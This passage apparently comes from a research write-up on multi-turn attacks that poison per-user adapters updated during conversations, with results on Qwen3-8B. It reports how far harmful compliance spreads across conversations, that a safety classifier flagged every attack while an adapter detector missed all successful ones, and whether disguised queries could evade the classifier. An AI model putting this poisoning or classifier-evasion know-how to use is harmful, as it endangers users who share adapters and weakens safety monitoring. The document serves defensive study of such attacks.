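where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ a constant. The less expected the text, the more it counts. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 3 divides the weight of every remaining query by about 20, but it changed success rates by at most four points. The service's optimizer rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which probably cancels most of a constant factor like this.

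If users shared an adapter, an attack in one conversation might affect others, but in a test on Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance spread little from one topic to another. With the conversation history removed, the model with an attacked adapter complied with the final request of the conversation used in the attack 8% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. It complied with the final requests of the other 99 conversations 2.1% of the time. The test didn't measure accuracy on ordinary questions, where Khattar and colleagues found the damage.

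Screening the queries worked better than inspecting the adapter. A safety classifier flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at the sixth or seventh query. A detector for the adapter measured whether it had made a fixed set of harmful answers more probable, but caught none of the 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. This detector tested for a general change, and the attack had mostly affected one request.

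Disguising the queries might defeat the classifier, but it seems to weaken the poisoning. In two other multi-turn attacks, the earlier queries looked harmless, and updating the weights on them did not consistently make the attacks more successful. Text apparently has to contain some of the harmful content to push the weights toward a harmful answer, and the classifier could detect that content. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* did not test queries written specifically to evade the classifier, or report how often the classifier would interrupt ordinary conversations.
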